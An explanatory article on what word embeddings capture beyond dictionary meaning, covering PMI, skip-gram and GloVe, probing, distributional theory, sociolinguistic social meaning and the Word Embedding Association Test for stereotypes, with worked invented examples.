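# What word embeddings encode beyond lexical meaning: pragmatic, social and cultural information

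## Word vectors and the kinds of information a dictionary leaves out

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program learns the numbers from a large body of text by tracking which other words appear nearby, so words with similar surroundings get similar lists. Engineers developed the technique to help computers process language, and large language models still depend on it. Since 2013, when a program called word2vec made the vectors quick to produce, sociologists, economists and historians have also studied them as evidence about the people who wrote the text.

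The dictionary entry for "nurse" describes an occupation but leaves out that many people picture a woman when they hear the word. Few dictionaries explain who says "workin'" instead of "working", or to whom. Speakers know such things, and this knowledge affects which words they use together. A program that learns only from neighbouring words could therefore pick it up, even if nobody intended it to. Whether that happens, and what such a claim means, depends on how the program builds its vectors.

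*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) traces word vectors to two ideas from the 1950s. Linguists such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed that words with similar neighbours have similar meanings, a claim now known as the distributional hypothesis. Firth's version was "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". The psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues studied people's emotional responses to words and found three main dimensions: valence (how pleasant the thing is), arousal (how intense the emotion is) and dominance (how much control it involves). On these scales, "heartbreak" is the point (2.5, 5.7, 3.6). These numbers describe the feeling associated with the word but not what it refers to. Vectors learned from text contain an unknown mixture of the two, which researchers have to work out.

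### From counts to vectors

The simplest word vector is a row of counts. A researcher picks a window, say four words on either side of the target word, and counts how often every other word in the vocabulary appears within it. Raw counts are misleading because "the" occurs near almost every word. A better measure is whether two words occur together more often than their frequencies alone would predict.

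In 1990 Church and Hanks, in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, proposed measuring this with a quantity from information theory, which later work calls pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / ( P(w) × P(c) ) ]

The numerator is the probability of seeing the word w and the context c together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the two were independent. A PMI of 0 means that they occur together as often as chance predicts, and each additional point doubles the ratio. In 15 million words of Associated Press news from 1987, "doctors" occurred 1,105 times and "nurses" 241 times. By chance, the two would hardly ever have appeared close together, but "nurses" followed "doctors" within a five-word window 30 times, which gives a PMI of 10.7.

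Church and Hanks also kept track of word order. In the agency's 1988 stories, "man" came before "woman" 256 times and after it 56 times, and "doctors" came before "nurses" 99 times and after it 10 times. They rightly described the list as showing "a wide variety of biases ranging from sexism to syntax". In the same table, "bread" came before "butter" 15 times and after it once, which reflects a fixed phrase rather than a prejudice, so a lopsided count alone is not enough to distinguish a social attitude from a fixed phrase.

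An invented example shows how a vector can encode both what a word refers to and an attitude toward it. "Estate tax" and "death tax" are two names for the same American tax. Suppose that a small corpus yields 1,000 word-context pairs, that each name occurs in 40 of them, and that the contexts "inheritance" and "burden" occur in 50 each. By chance, we would expect each name to occur with each context in 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.05 = 2 pairs.

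| | Meetings with "inheritance" | PMI | Meetings with "burden" | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "estate tax" | 16 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| "death tax" | 16 | 3 | 8 | 2 |

With the two PMI scores as coordinates, "death tax" is the vector (3, 2) and "estate tax" is (3, 0). The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v, w) = v·w / ( |v| |w| )

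Here v·w, the dot product, is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and |v| is the length of v. Dividing by the lengths keeps frequent words, which have long count vectors, from looking similar to everything. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For the two taxes it is 9 / (√13 × 3), or 0.83. Jurafsky and Martin use raw Wikipedia counts and get 0.996 for "digital" and "information", and 0.018 for "cherry" and "information".

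So the two names lie close together, as names for the same thing should. Subtracting one vector from the other leaves (0, 2), and this difference represents the political slant. The 2 comes from "burden", which accounts for 8 of the 40 pairs with "death tax" and 2 of the 40 with "estate tax". That is a ratio of four, and log₂ 4 is 2. The cosine measures only the size of the disagreement, while the difference also gives its direction. Two cautions apply even in this toy case. Church and Hanks ignored any pair that occurred together five times or fewer, because PMI is unstable at small counts, and their rule would exclude the score for "estate tax" and "burden". A person also has to interpret the second coordinate as political, because nothing in the arithmetic identifies it that way.

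Real vocabularies run to tens of thousands of words, and rows of that length are mostly zeros. Modern methods compress them into a few hundred numbers. The best-known method is skip-gram, one of the two algorithms in word2vec, in the version that Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, introduced. It starts by giving every word a random vector and then reads through the text. On meeting "apricot jam", it treats "jam" as a true neighbour of "apricot" and draws a handful of random words, perhaps "Tolstoy" and "matrix", as false ones. It then adjusts the vectors to increase

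log σ(c·w) + log σ(−n₁·w) + … + log σ(−nₖ·w)

where w is the vector for "apricot", c the one for "jam", the n's belong to the random words, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In effect "apricot" moves towards "jam" and away from "Tolstoy". After many millions of such nudges, words with similar neighbours have drifted together.

Matsui and Ferrara (2022), in *Word Embedding for Social Sciences*, call this prediction task a "fake" problem because researchers want only the vectors, not the predictions. Training rewards vectors for encoding anything about a word that helps predict its neighbours, whether or not it is part of the word's meaning. If politicians who say "death tax" also tend to say "burden", the vector for "death tax" predicts better when it reflects that pattern. The toy example is also closer to practice than it looks. Jurafsky and Martin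 cite a proof by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg that skip-gram implicitly fits a table of counts with a PMI weighting.

Two-word terms such as "estate tax" need an extra step before training. Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the meanings of "Canada" and "Air" don't combine to give the airline Air Canada, so they searched the text for words that occur together unusually often and merged each such phrase into a single unit.

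GloVe, the other widely used method, starts from co-occurrence counts for the whole corpus. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) argued in *GloVe* that ratios of co-occurrence probabilities show meaning more clearly than the probabilities themselves. In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" was 0.085 times as likely. The ratios were close to 1 for "water" (1.36), which goes with both, and "fashion" (0.96), which goes with neither. GloVe is therefore designed so that the vector for "ice" minus the vector for "steam", multiplied by the vector for a context word, gives the logarithm of that word's ratio. It fits the dot product of each pair of word vectors, plus a constant for each word, to the logarithm of the pair's joint count, giving rare pairs little weight. Subtracting "estate tax" from "death tax" likewise took the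 difference between two vectors. GloVe makes such differences meaningful by design, and much of the later research on social information relies on them.

A researcher's choices affect what the vectors encode. Jurafsky and Martin describe an experiment in which the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts" were other fictional schools when the window was two words on either side, but "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy" when it was five. Random starting values make the vectors differ between two runs on the same text, and a single document can shift the result, so Jurafsky and Martin recommend training many times on resampled documents and averaging the results. Matsui and Ferrara add that common similarity measures can agree on average but differ in particular cases.

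### One vector per word, or one per occurrence

Skip-gram and GloVe produce static embeddings, which give each word one vector regardless of the sentence. "Mouse" has the same vector whether it means the rodent or the computer device. A contextual embedding is a vector that a language model computes for one occurrence of a word, based on the surrounding text. BERT, which Google released in 2018, popularised the approach.

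Contextual models contain static vectors too. Current language models are transformers, networks that first look up each word in an input table with one fixed vector per entry. Later layers then add information from the rest of the text. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) asked whether the entries in such a table contain anything about meaning or are just placeholders. They took the table of RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model with 50,265 entries of 768 numbers each, used an algorithm to sort the entries into 200 clusters, and read through the result. They judged that 67 clusters clearly grouped words by meaning, and some of these had little to do with reference or topic. One contained "yeah", "okay" and "oh", and another contained "horrible", "ridiculous" and "disgusting".

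It is easy to read too much into a cluster when judging it by eye. The five entries nearest the centre of the cluster that Grindrod and Grindrod label "high register terms" are "esteem", "terrorism", "abortion", "commerce" and "significant", which could equally be a list of newspaper topics. For a firmer statistical check, they used ratings from human participants to compare the spread of scores within each cluster with 100,000 random draws of the same size. For pleasantness, 27 clusters fell outside the range produced by chance. For taboo, six did, but they discounted two that contained only one rated word each, and three of the remaining four consisted of medical terms, words about sex and gender, and negative events. The pleasantness result is therefore solid, but the taboo result may reflect subject matter. RoBERTa is also small compared with current models.

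The entries in an input table don't match words one to one. "Dog" has several entries, depending on capitalization and whether a space comes before it. The table holds less common forms only as fragments, so a spelling like "workin'" may have no entry of its own.

Contextual vectors raise a different difficulty, because they include information from the rest of the sentence. A researcher might be able to tell from the vector of "closing", in "Would you mind closing the door?" and similar sentences, that the request is polite, but that information may come entirely from "would you mind". To show that the word itself carries the information, and not just the sentence, the researcher would need to use the word's static vector or average its contextual vectors over many different sentences.

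### What the information is about

A word's denotation is what it refers to, and it forms the core of lexical meaning. "Estate tax" and "death tax" have the same denotation. Connotation is the attitude or association that a word also conveys. "Knockoff" is more disparaging than "replica", though both can describe the same object. Pragmatic information concerns how people use a word in a situation, including its politeness, its formality, the stance it expresses and what a speaker implies by choosing it. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "H2O", which would be out of place in a hiking guide. Social information concerns the groups of people who use a word or whom it describes. For example, "colour" suggests that the writer learned British spelling. Cultural information consists of associations that a community shares and that can differ in another community or period. "White", for example,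 suggests weddings in much of Europe and mourning in parts of Asia.

These categories overlap. "Death tax" expresses hostility to the tax and also suggests the speaker's party. In *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020) even label connotation by the speaker's party. Not everyone agrees that all this information lies outside lexical meaning. Jurafsky and Martin count the difference in genre between "H2O" and "water" as part of the words' meaning, and theorists dispute whether lexical meaning has a sharp boundary.

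For judging evidence, it is more useful to distinguish information about the thing described from information about the speaker or the situation. In word2vec vectors trained on news text, "father" is to "doctor" as "mother" is to "nurse". This is information about nurses, or about what writers assume about them, and it can enter the vectors regardless of who is writing. The spelling "workin'", by contrast, is a clue to the speaker's region or class and to how relaxed the conversation is, but adds nothing about the work itself.

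Writers seldom state their region or class, so word vectors have to encode this information indirectly. People who write "workin'" also tend to write "ain't" and "y'all", and so do people who write "nothin'". "Workin'" and "nothin'" therefore acquire similar neighbours, and similar vectors, even if they rarely appear in the same sentence. According to structural linguistics, a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words. Arseniev-Koehler (2021), in *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings*, infers from this that readers will understand two spellings alike if people use them in the same way, but that the spellings will evoke slightly different interpretations of the same object if usage differs systematically, as it does between British and American spellings.

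The two kinds of information require different tests. A researcher can check whether vectors reflect beliefs about nurses by comparing them with surveys of stereotypes or with employment figures. Checking whether they reflect who is speaking requires texts by known authors, or pairs of words that share a denotation but have different users. The second kind of test is easier to get wrong. If most of the text containing "workin'" consists of country songs, its vector will reflect what the songs are about, and a program that seems to detect Southern speakers may be detecting those subjects instead. Spelling can also mislead. fastText, an extension of word2vec, builds each word's vector partly from short strings of letters, so its vectors for "workin'" and "nothin'" would be similar no matter who wrote the words. Passing the first kind of test doesn't imply passing the second, since vectors that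 place "nurse" near words for women may still give no clue to whether a nurse or a doctor is talking.

### Three claims in the word "encodes"

Researchers often write that embeddings "encode" gender, class, or politeness. The verb can mean that the information can be decoded from the vectors, that the vectors represent it in a simple form, or that some model uses it. Information can be decodable without being in a simple form, or be in a simple form that no model uses.

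Decodable information is information that some measure can recover. A common measure is a probe, a small model trained to predict a label, such as "formal" or "informal", from fixed vectors. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, expresses the underlying idea as mutual information, the average of PMI over all the combinations that occur: knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the label. This standard is easy to meet. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the printing works. A probe may also recover something other than its label. Yetman describes an experiment in which Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained probes to separate true from false statements using the internal states of a language model. The probes were right 72 to 97 per cent of the time, but some did worse than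 chance on negated versions of the same statements. They had detected a feature that correlated with truth in the training sentences.

A stronger claim is that the information takes a simple form, a direction, so that moving a vector that way makes the word more feminine, say, or more formal. The classic evidence comes from Mikolov and colleagues, who reported that the vector for "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is closer to "Paris" than to any other word. Such demonstrations make the method look slightly better than it is. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the nearest word is usually one of the three in the sum, or a variant of one, and that researchers have to exclude these by hand. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) distinguishes two uses of a direction in modern language models: reading a property off it, and pushing a vector along it to see what changes. Only the second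 is evidence about whether the model uses the property.

The strongest claim is that a model uses the information, and probes alone cannot establish it. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, a network's internal states can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) found that some researchers overlook this difference and treat good probe results as evidence of how the original model does its task. Yetman's test for use is to alter the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes in the corresponding way.

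Yetman recounts a case outside language that shows the claims are distinct. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, then tried to recover the position of the pieces from its internal states. When they labelled the squares black, white or empty, only complex probes succeeded, so the board was decodable but apparently not in a simple form. Neel Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares "mine", "yours" or empty, from the point of view of the player to move, and found that a simple linear probe worked, so the simple form had been there under labels the first team had not tried. Nanda's team then added a vector that flipped one piece from "yours" to "mine", and the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, which was evidence that it used the information. If the moves had stayed the same, the result would have been less conclusive,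 because networks often hold the same information in several places and can use another copy.

Static vectors, such as those in a word2vec table, do nothing on their own. The slant in the vector for "death tax" affects nobody until someone builds a search engine or a classifier that takes the vectors as input.

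## What theory says word co-occurrence can and cannot carry

The vector for "death tax" acquired a political slant because people who dislike the tax write different words around its name. Politeness, social class and irony may or may not affect word vectors in the same way. About sixty years before word2vec, linguists were already debating what a word's context reveals, and the two linguists whom engineers cite most often held different views.

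### Harris and Firth on context

In 1954 Zellig Harris compared "oculist", "eye-doctor" and "lawyer". The first two occur in nearly the same surroundings, while "lawyer" shares only some of them. He generalised that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". Sahlgren (2008), in *The distributional hypothesis*, notes that this correlation gives linguists a method but leaves open which surroundings to count and which kind of meaning the differences reflect.

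He built two models of "knife" from the same ten million words of school texts. One linked words that occurred in the same passages of about 150 words, and its closest associates for "knife" included "cut", "blade", "Noni" and "Nimuk". Noni, whom no dictionary mentions under "knife", is a boy in a story where a knife plays a key role, and Nimuk is his dog. The other model linked words that had the same surrounding words, up to two on either side, and it gave "hammer", "shovel" and "spoon".

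In *What company do words keep?*, Brunila and LaViolette (2022) read J. R. Firth and Zellig Harris closely and found that their theories differ in many ways. Harris wanted an account of language "complete without intrusion of other features such as history or meaning". Firth's famous line about the company a word keeps concerned only collocation, the habitual pairing of words, which he considered one of several "modes of meaning". He also wanted linguists to describe the "context of situation": who takes part, what they do, which objects matter and what effect the words have. His student T. F. Mitchell did so for market trading in what is now Libya, where the relevant facts included people's trades, class origins and education. A program that trains word vectors receives the collocations but not the other modes of meaning or the context of situation.

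Harris (1952) wrote in *Discourse Analysis* that linguistics had "no equipment for taking the social situation into account". He gave the example of "How are you", which is a greeting and not a question about health. But he saw a possible solution: every text arises in some situation, so texts by one person or social group might share formal patterns. He said this was an empirical question.

### What skip-gram converges on

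In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which values skip-gram training pushes the vectors towards. Take one word w and one context c, and call their dot product x. The parts of the training objective that involve this pair add up to

#(w,c) · log σ(x) + k · [ #(w) · #(c) / |D| ] · log σ(−x)

Here #(w,c) is the number of times the pair occurs, #(w) and #(c) are the separate counts, |D| is the number of pairs in the corpus, and k is how many random false neighbours the program draws for each true one. The expression in square brackets is the number of meetings that chance would produce. As x rises, the left-hand term rises and the right-hand term falls, so the sum has a peak. Setting the slope to zero locates it:

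w·c = log [ #(w,c) · |D| / ( #(w) · #(c) ) ] − log k = PMI(w,c) − log k

If every pair reaches its peak, multiplying the word vectors by the context vectors reproduces the complete table of PMI scores, each lowered by log k. Splitting a table into two factors like this is called factorisation, and skip-gram does it implicitly because it never builds the table.

In the invented tax corpus, "death tax" met "burden" 8 times where chance predicted 2. With k = 1 the dot product should settle at log 4, or 1.39 in the natural logarithms used here. For "estate tax", with 2 meetings against an expected 2, it should settle at 0. With k = 5 both values drop by 1.61 and the gap between them stays at 1.39. The shift is the same for every pair, so it cancels when a researcher subtracts one word's vector from another's:

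(w₁ − w₂)·c = log [ P(c | w₁) / P(c | w₂) ]

P(c | w) is the share of w's contexts that are c. The difference between two word vectors therefore shows which contexts make up a larger share for one word than for the other, and by how much.

The formula does not account for the cause of the imbalance. "Burden" might be more common near one word because of a party's rhetoric, a regional dialect, a newspaper's house style or a single story. Any of these can affect the vector, even if it is not part of the word's dictionary meaning. Anything that does not change a word's contexts, however, cannot change its ideal vector. This applies beyond skip-gram, since *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) relates GloVe and an older method that directly compresses the PMI table to the same scores.

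Real vectors only approximate the ideal. *InfiniteWalk* (2020) notes that the proof assumes vectors with at least as many numbers as there are words or contexts, although later work relaxed the assumptions. Levy and Goldberg tested the approximation on English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 189,533 terms. With k = 1, vectors of 100 numbers fell 31.4 per cent short of the best possible value of the objective, and vectors of 1,000 numbers 7.4 per cent short. The errors are mostly on rare pairs, because the objective penalises mistakes on frequent pairs more heavily. In most corpora, "nurse" appears near "she" far more often than "workin'" appears near any word, so compression probably damages information about dialect more than information about occupations.

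### Which kinds of meaning fit the method

Whether a record of contexts amounts to meaning depends on how one reads Harris. Arseniev-Koehler describes a weak reading, in which a word's meaning, whatever that is, correlates with its patterns of use, and a strong one, in which the patterns are the meaning. Sahlgren defends something close to the strong reading, arguing that the vectors model "the meanings that are in the text" rather than those in people's heads or in the world. Arseniev-Koehler leans towards a middle position, in which people learn part of what words mean from how others combine them. The weak reading is enough for measuring stereotypes or politeness if the researcher checks the vectors against something outside the text.

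Arseniev-Koehler examines how far word vectors put three premises of structural linguistics into practice. The premises are that a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, that a coherent, shared system underlies people's varied use of words, and that linguists can study this system as if it did not change. Critics have disputed all three, and she finds that their objections apply more to some kinds of word vector than to others.

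One objection is that people also learn words through their senses. She cites an experiment in which word2vec placed "apple" near "pear" and "fruit", while a version also trained on sounds placed it near "bite", "chips" and "chew". Interpretations also differ within a community. How people interpret "awesome" varies with their age, gender and even neighbourhood, but a static embedding has one vector for the word. Meanings change over time too. Word2vec adjusts its vectors with every passage it processes, so she regards it as a model of a changing system that researchers freeze for analysis, though she finds the practical methods for tracking change limited. She also warns that measuring morality as a line from evil to good assumes that a word can't move towards both.

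Contextual embeddings solve part of the coherence problem because a word's vector changes with the words around it. In a 2019 study that Arseniev-Koehler cites, a single fixed vector could explain on average less than 5 per cent of the variation among a word's contextual vectors. She concludes that contextual embeddings are still insensitive to who produced the language, where and why. That is slightly too strong, because a contextual model can use a word like "y'all" as a clue about the author. Her conclusion does hold for information that the text doesn't reflect.

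### The sociolinguists' case

Sociolinguists study the variation that a single shared vector averages away. Nguyen, Rosseel and Grieve (2021), in *On learning and representing social meaning in NLP*, separate a word's referential meaning from its social meaning, which is information about the background and identity of the person using it. "How are you doing?", "How are you doin?" and "How are you doinggg?" are the same question but convey different things about the speaker. Similarly, a speaker who says "diapers" and "trunk" is probably American, while one who says "nappies" and "boot" is probably British.

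Language engineers have often treated such variants as noise. Some convert them to standard spelling before training, and others adjust the training so that a misspelled word gets a vector close to that of the correct spelling. Nguyen and colleagues object that both practices remove social meaning. They want variants to have distinct vectors wherever social meaning matters to the task.

Keeping variant forms apart wouldn't be enough, because one form can have several social meanings. In experiments on American speech, the sociolinguist Campbell-Kibler found that a speaker introduced as a professor sounded knowledgeable when saying "coming", but the same speaker introduced as an experienced professional sounded knowledgeable when saying "comin'". Sociolinguists call the full set of meanings that a form can evoke its indexical field. *Social Meaning and Linguistic Variation* describes how this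 field changes as people use variants in particular interactions and give them new meanings. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that contextual vectors suit social meaning better than static ones, but that no model can learn it from linguistic context alone.

Nguyen and colleagues' examples suggest that text carries some social meaning but not all of it. "Diapers" and "trunk" occur in American writing alongside other American words, so text alone should be largely enough to identify them as American. The researchers accept that social meaning can be partly recovered from form. In another example, William Labov's classic study of Martha's Vineyard, an island off the American coast, fishermen who resented the tourist trade pronounced the vowels in "right" and "house" differently from islanders who looked to the mainland. Standard spelling doesn't show this difference, so no amount of ordinary text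 would reveal it. Sociolinguists have studied pronunciation much more than spelling, which is one reason why there was no dataset in 2021 for checking whether vectors capture social meaning.

### Whether lexical meaning has an edge

Describing information in word vectors as "beyond lexical meaning" assumes that lexical meaning has a boundary, and many theorists doubt that it does. The dispute goes back to a puzzle from Gottlob Frege, which Webson and colleagues restate with a modern example. "Undocumented workers are undocumented workers" is trivial, but "Undocumented workers are illegal aliens" is not, even though both phrases refer to the same people. Frege inferred that a word's meaning includes how it presents its referent as well as the referent itself.

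Two-factor theories divide meaning into reference and conceptual role. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* describes conceptual role as the part an expression plays in a person's language or thinking, which includes the inferences people draw from it. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, traces the idea of conceptual role to Ludwig Wittgenstein and Wilfrid Sellars. Webson and colleagues base their distinction between denotation and connotation on this two-factor view. But a two-factor theorist counts both factors as meaning, so the theory supports separating reference from everything else but gives no reason to place connotation outside a word's meaning.

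Even that distinction is hard to make in data. For one collection of news articles, Webson and colleagues had labels for each publisher's politics but none for what the words referred to. They therefore counted whatever the political labels didn't explain as denotation, and conceded that this felt "a bit backward".

According to encyclopaedic theories, which are common in cognitive linguistics, there is no principled line between knowledge of a word and knowledge of the world. On this view, knowing the word "nurse" includes knowing about hospitals, uniforms and who usually does the job. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses a similarly broad definition of word meaning, which covers what a word refers to and how people use and understand it in context. Under that definition, politeness and formality are part of lexical meaning.

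The same dispute now extends to language models. The Open Encyclopedia's entry on distributional semantics calls a large language model's input vectors "effectively the lexicon of the LLM", and Grindrod and Grindrod examined these vectors in RoBERTa. One of their clusters contains "Trump", "Obama" and "Putin". It is arguably a fact about the world that these people are politicians, especially for philosophers who think that a name means only its bearer. Another cluster contains "incredible", "fantastic" and "amazing", and approval is arguably central to what those words mean. The same training process put both kinds of information into the vectors, and Grindrod and Grindrod describe the distinction between them as "somewhat blurred". Levy and Goldberg's proof doesn't cover transformers, but one would expect this mixture from any training that rewards predicting words from their surroundings.

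Grindrod and Grindrod tested a more radical position, meaning eliminativism, which holds that speakers need no store of word meanings because they can work out what an utterance means without one. Their results are good evidence that RoBERTa's input vectors carry information about meaning, though a language model could have worked without such a store. In 73 of the 200 clusters, the words had an improbable spread of scores on at least one of five measures, such as pleasantness or concreteness. In the cluster with "horrible" and "disgusting", 79 per cent of the rated words scored below 4 for pleasantness, compared with 18 per cent of all the rated words in the table. Grindrod and Grindrod also say that language models require a store of word meanings, but their evidence can't establish this because they never altered the entries to see whether the model would work without them.

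The objection therefore defeats any claim that depends on a sharp boundary. It weakens the experiments much less, because a researcher can hold reference constant and examine what still differs. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this and suggest starting with spelling, since paraphrases rarely refer to exactly the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning* provides a more useful division for static vectors, with a working definition that ties lexical entries to what convention attaches to a word. A table with one vector per word can represent only what is conventional, such as the hostility now attached to "death tax", and not the sarcasm in one person's use of "great" on a particular occasion.

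### Three predictions

A word's contexts are an average over everybody who uses it. If s stands for a group of speakers, then

P(c | w) = Σₛ P(s | w) · P(c | w, s)

where P(s | w) is the share of the word's uses that come from group s, and P(c | w, s) is how often c appears near the word when that group uses it. Combined with the factorisation result, this yields predictions about what researchers should find in the vectors.

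**Associations of the thing described should be strong.** If most groups of writers use "she" more often near "nurse" than near "doctor", they shift the average in the same direction, and the pairs are frequent enough to survive compression. Accurate reports from hospitals where most nurses are women would have the same effect as stereotyped writing, so we can't tell prejudice from description by the strength of an association alone. Weak or erratic associations for familiar occupations would count against the theory.

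**Word embeddings should encode information about speakers only where it affects the nearby words.** Suppose, with invented figures, that Southerners write four-fifths of all instances of "workin'" and one-fifth of all instances of "working", and that "y'all" makes up 5 per cent of the contexts of either spelling in Southern writing and 1 per cent elsewhere. Then "y'all" makes up 4.2 per cent of the contexts of "workin'" overall and 1.8 per cent of those of "working", a ratio of 2.3. If both groups used "y'all" equally often, the ratio would be 1, and that context would not help separate the two vectors, even though Southerners would still write the same share of each spelling. Even when the groups do differ in their use of "y'all", averaging across them reduces a fivefold difference to a little over twofold, so signals of this kind should generally be fainter than associations with the thing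 described.

Brunila and LaViolette describe two ways researchers can supply the missing information. Researchers can train separate vectors on each group's texts, or give authors and documents their own vectors in the same space as the words. Either method may work well, but its success would show what the added labels contribute and would provide little evidence about vectors trained on undivided text.

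**Static vectors should lack meaning that depends on a single utterance.** A static model gives each word one vector, so it can't distinguish a sincere "great" from a sarcastic one. It is still unclear how much of politeness, formality and implied meaning belongs to words and how much depends on the occasion. "Please" is polite by convention, so its vector could carry that information. A static vector might even reflect that people often use a word sarcastically, because it averages over the word's uses. Contextual vectors can go further when the surrounding text reveals the speaker's intention. But if two people send the one-word message "Great" and only one of them means it, a model that receives only the text will compute the same vector for both.

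## Association tests: measuring stereotypes by similarity

If the theory is right, word vectors should reflect what writers commonly associate with nurses, engineers or insects. To check this, researchers need a separate measure of those associations, and psychologists already had one. In the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998, people sort words into paired categories as fast as they can. They respond faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairings are reversed. The difference in speed measures the association and can reveal attitudes that people would not state openly.

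*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which makes the same comparison for word vectors, using cosine similarity in place of response time. Researchers in this field use "bias" for any association the test detects, whether it concerns insects or people.

### How the test works

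The researcher chooses four lists of words. Two of them, X and Y, contain the targets, which are the things under study, such as technical occupations and caring or clerical ones. The other two, A and B, contain the attributes, such as words for men ("he", "son", "brother") and words for women ("she", "daughter", "sister"). Each target word w gets a score:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

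A positive score means that w is closer, on average, to the words in A. The test statistic adds up the scores in X and subtracts those in Y:

S(X, Y, A, B) = Σ s(x, A, B) − Σ s(y, A, B)

S grows with the length of the lists, so researchers usually report an effect size, which divides the difference between the two average scores by the spread of all the scores:

d = [ mean of s over X − mean of s over Y ] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

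The last step is a permutation test, which measures how often an arbitrary grouping of the same words would give as large a difference. It pools the target words, divides them into two equal groups in every possible way and computes S for each division. The p-value is the share of divisions with a larger S than the original grouping.

In an invented example, X contains "engineer" and "plumber", and Y contains "librarian" and "nurse". "Engineer" has an average cosine of 0.35 with the male words and 0.25 with the female words, so it scores 0.10. "Plumber" scores 0.06, "librarian" −0.04 and "nurse" −0.08. The averages are 0.08 for X and −0.06 for Y, a difference of 0.14. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.073 under the population formula, which divides the sum of squared deviations by four, and 0.084 under the sample formula, which divides it by three. Dividing the difference by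 the standard deviation gives an effect size of 1.92 or 1.67, respectively. Psychologists conventionally call anything above 0.8 large, and the maximum for the population version is 2.

Four words allow only six divisions:

| First group | Second group | S |
|---|---|---|
| engineer, plumber | librarian, nurse | 0.28 |
| engineer, librarian | plumber, nurse | 0.08 |
| engineer, nurse | plumber, librarian | 0 |
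| plumber, librarian | engineer, nurse | 0 |
| plumber, nurse | engineer, librarian | −0.08 |
| librarian, nurse | engineer, plumber | −0.28 |

Only the real division reaches 0.28, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. Four words can't give a lower p-value, however far apart their scores are, so they can't reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. An effect can therefore be close to the maximum size with almost no evidence behind it. The published formula can obscure this because it counts only divisions that exceed the real one, which here would give a p-value of zero. With short lists, it is safer to include the real division in the count. The problem fades quickly as the lists grow, since eight words in each target set allow 12,870 divisions.

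### Ten comparisons and two sets of statistics

Caliskan and colleagues used the largest set of pretrained vectors that the makers of GloVe had released. It was trained on 840 billion words of web text and represents each of 2.2 million word forms with 300 numbers. They took their word lists from earlier studies, mostly the IATs they wanted to reproduce, which kept them from choosing words that suited their hypothesis. They then repeated the tests on word2vec vectors trained on about 100 billion words of Google News.

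| Targets | Attributes | People (IAT), d | GloVe, d | word2vec, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments / weapons | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American / African American names | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| The same, with names from a résumé study | pleasant / unpleasant | none | 1.50 | 1.24 |
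| The same, with a shorter attribute list | pleasant / unpleasant | none | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Male / female names | career / family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics / arts | male / female | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science / arts | male / female | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental / physical disease | temporary / permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young / old people's names | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

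All ten GloVe results were statistically significant, and the eight that could be compared with human results went in the same direction. With word2vec, the age result disappeared and the main race result shrank by more than half. Caliskan and colleagues attributed the weaker replication to noise, because uncommon names appear even less often in a smaller corpus.

The human effect size in each row reflects variation among people, and the GloVe effect size reflects variation among words, so the larger GloVe value for careers does not mean that GloVe is more than twice as biased as people. Caliskan and colleagues write that the subjects in their experiments "are words, not people". A low p-value means that the words in one list differ consistently from those in the other, but it doesn't measure how much the writers disagreed among themselves.

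The résumé rows call for more cautious interpretation. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés identical except for the name, and applicants with European American names were 50 per cent more likely to be offered an interview. In the first draft of the vector study, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) say they assumed that closeness to pleasant words could stand in for an interview invitation. Their result shows that the names differ in pleasantness, but it can't show that employers acted on that difference.

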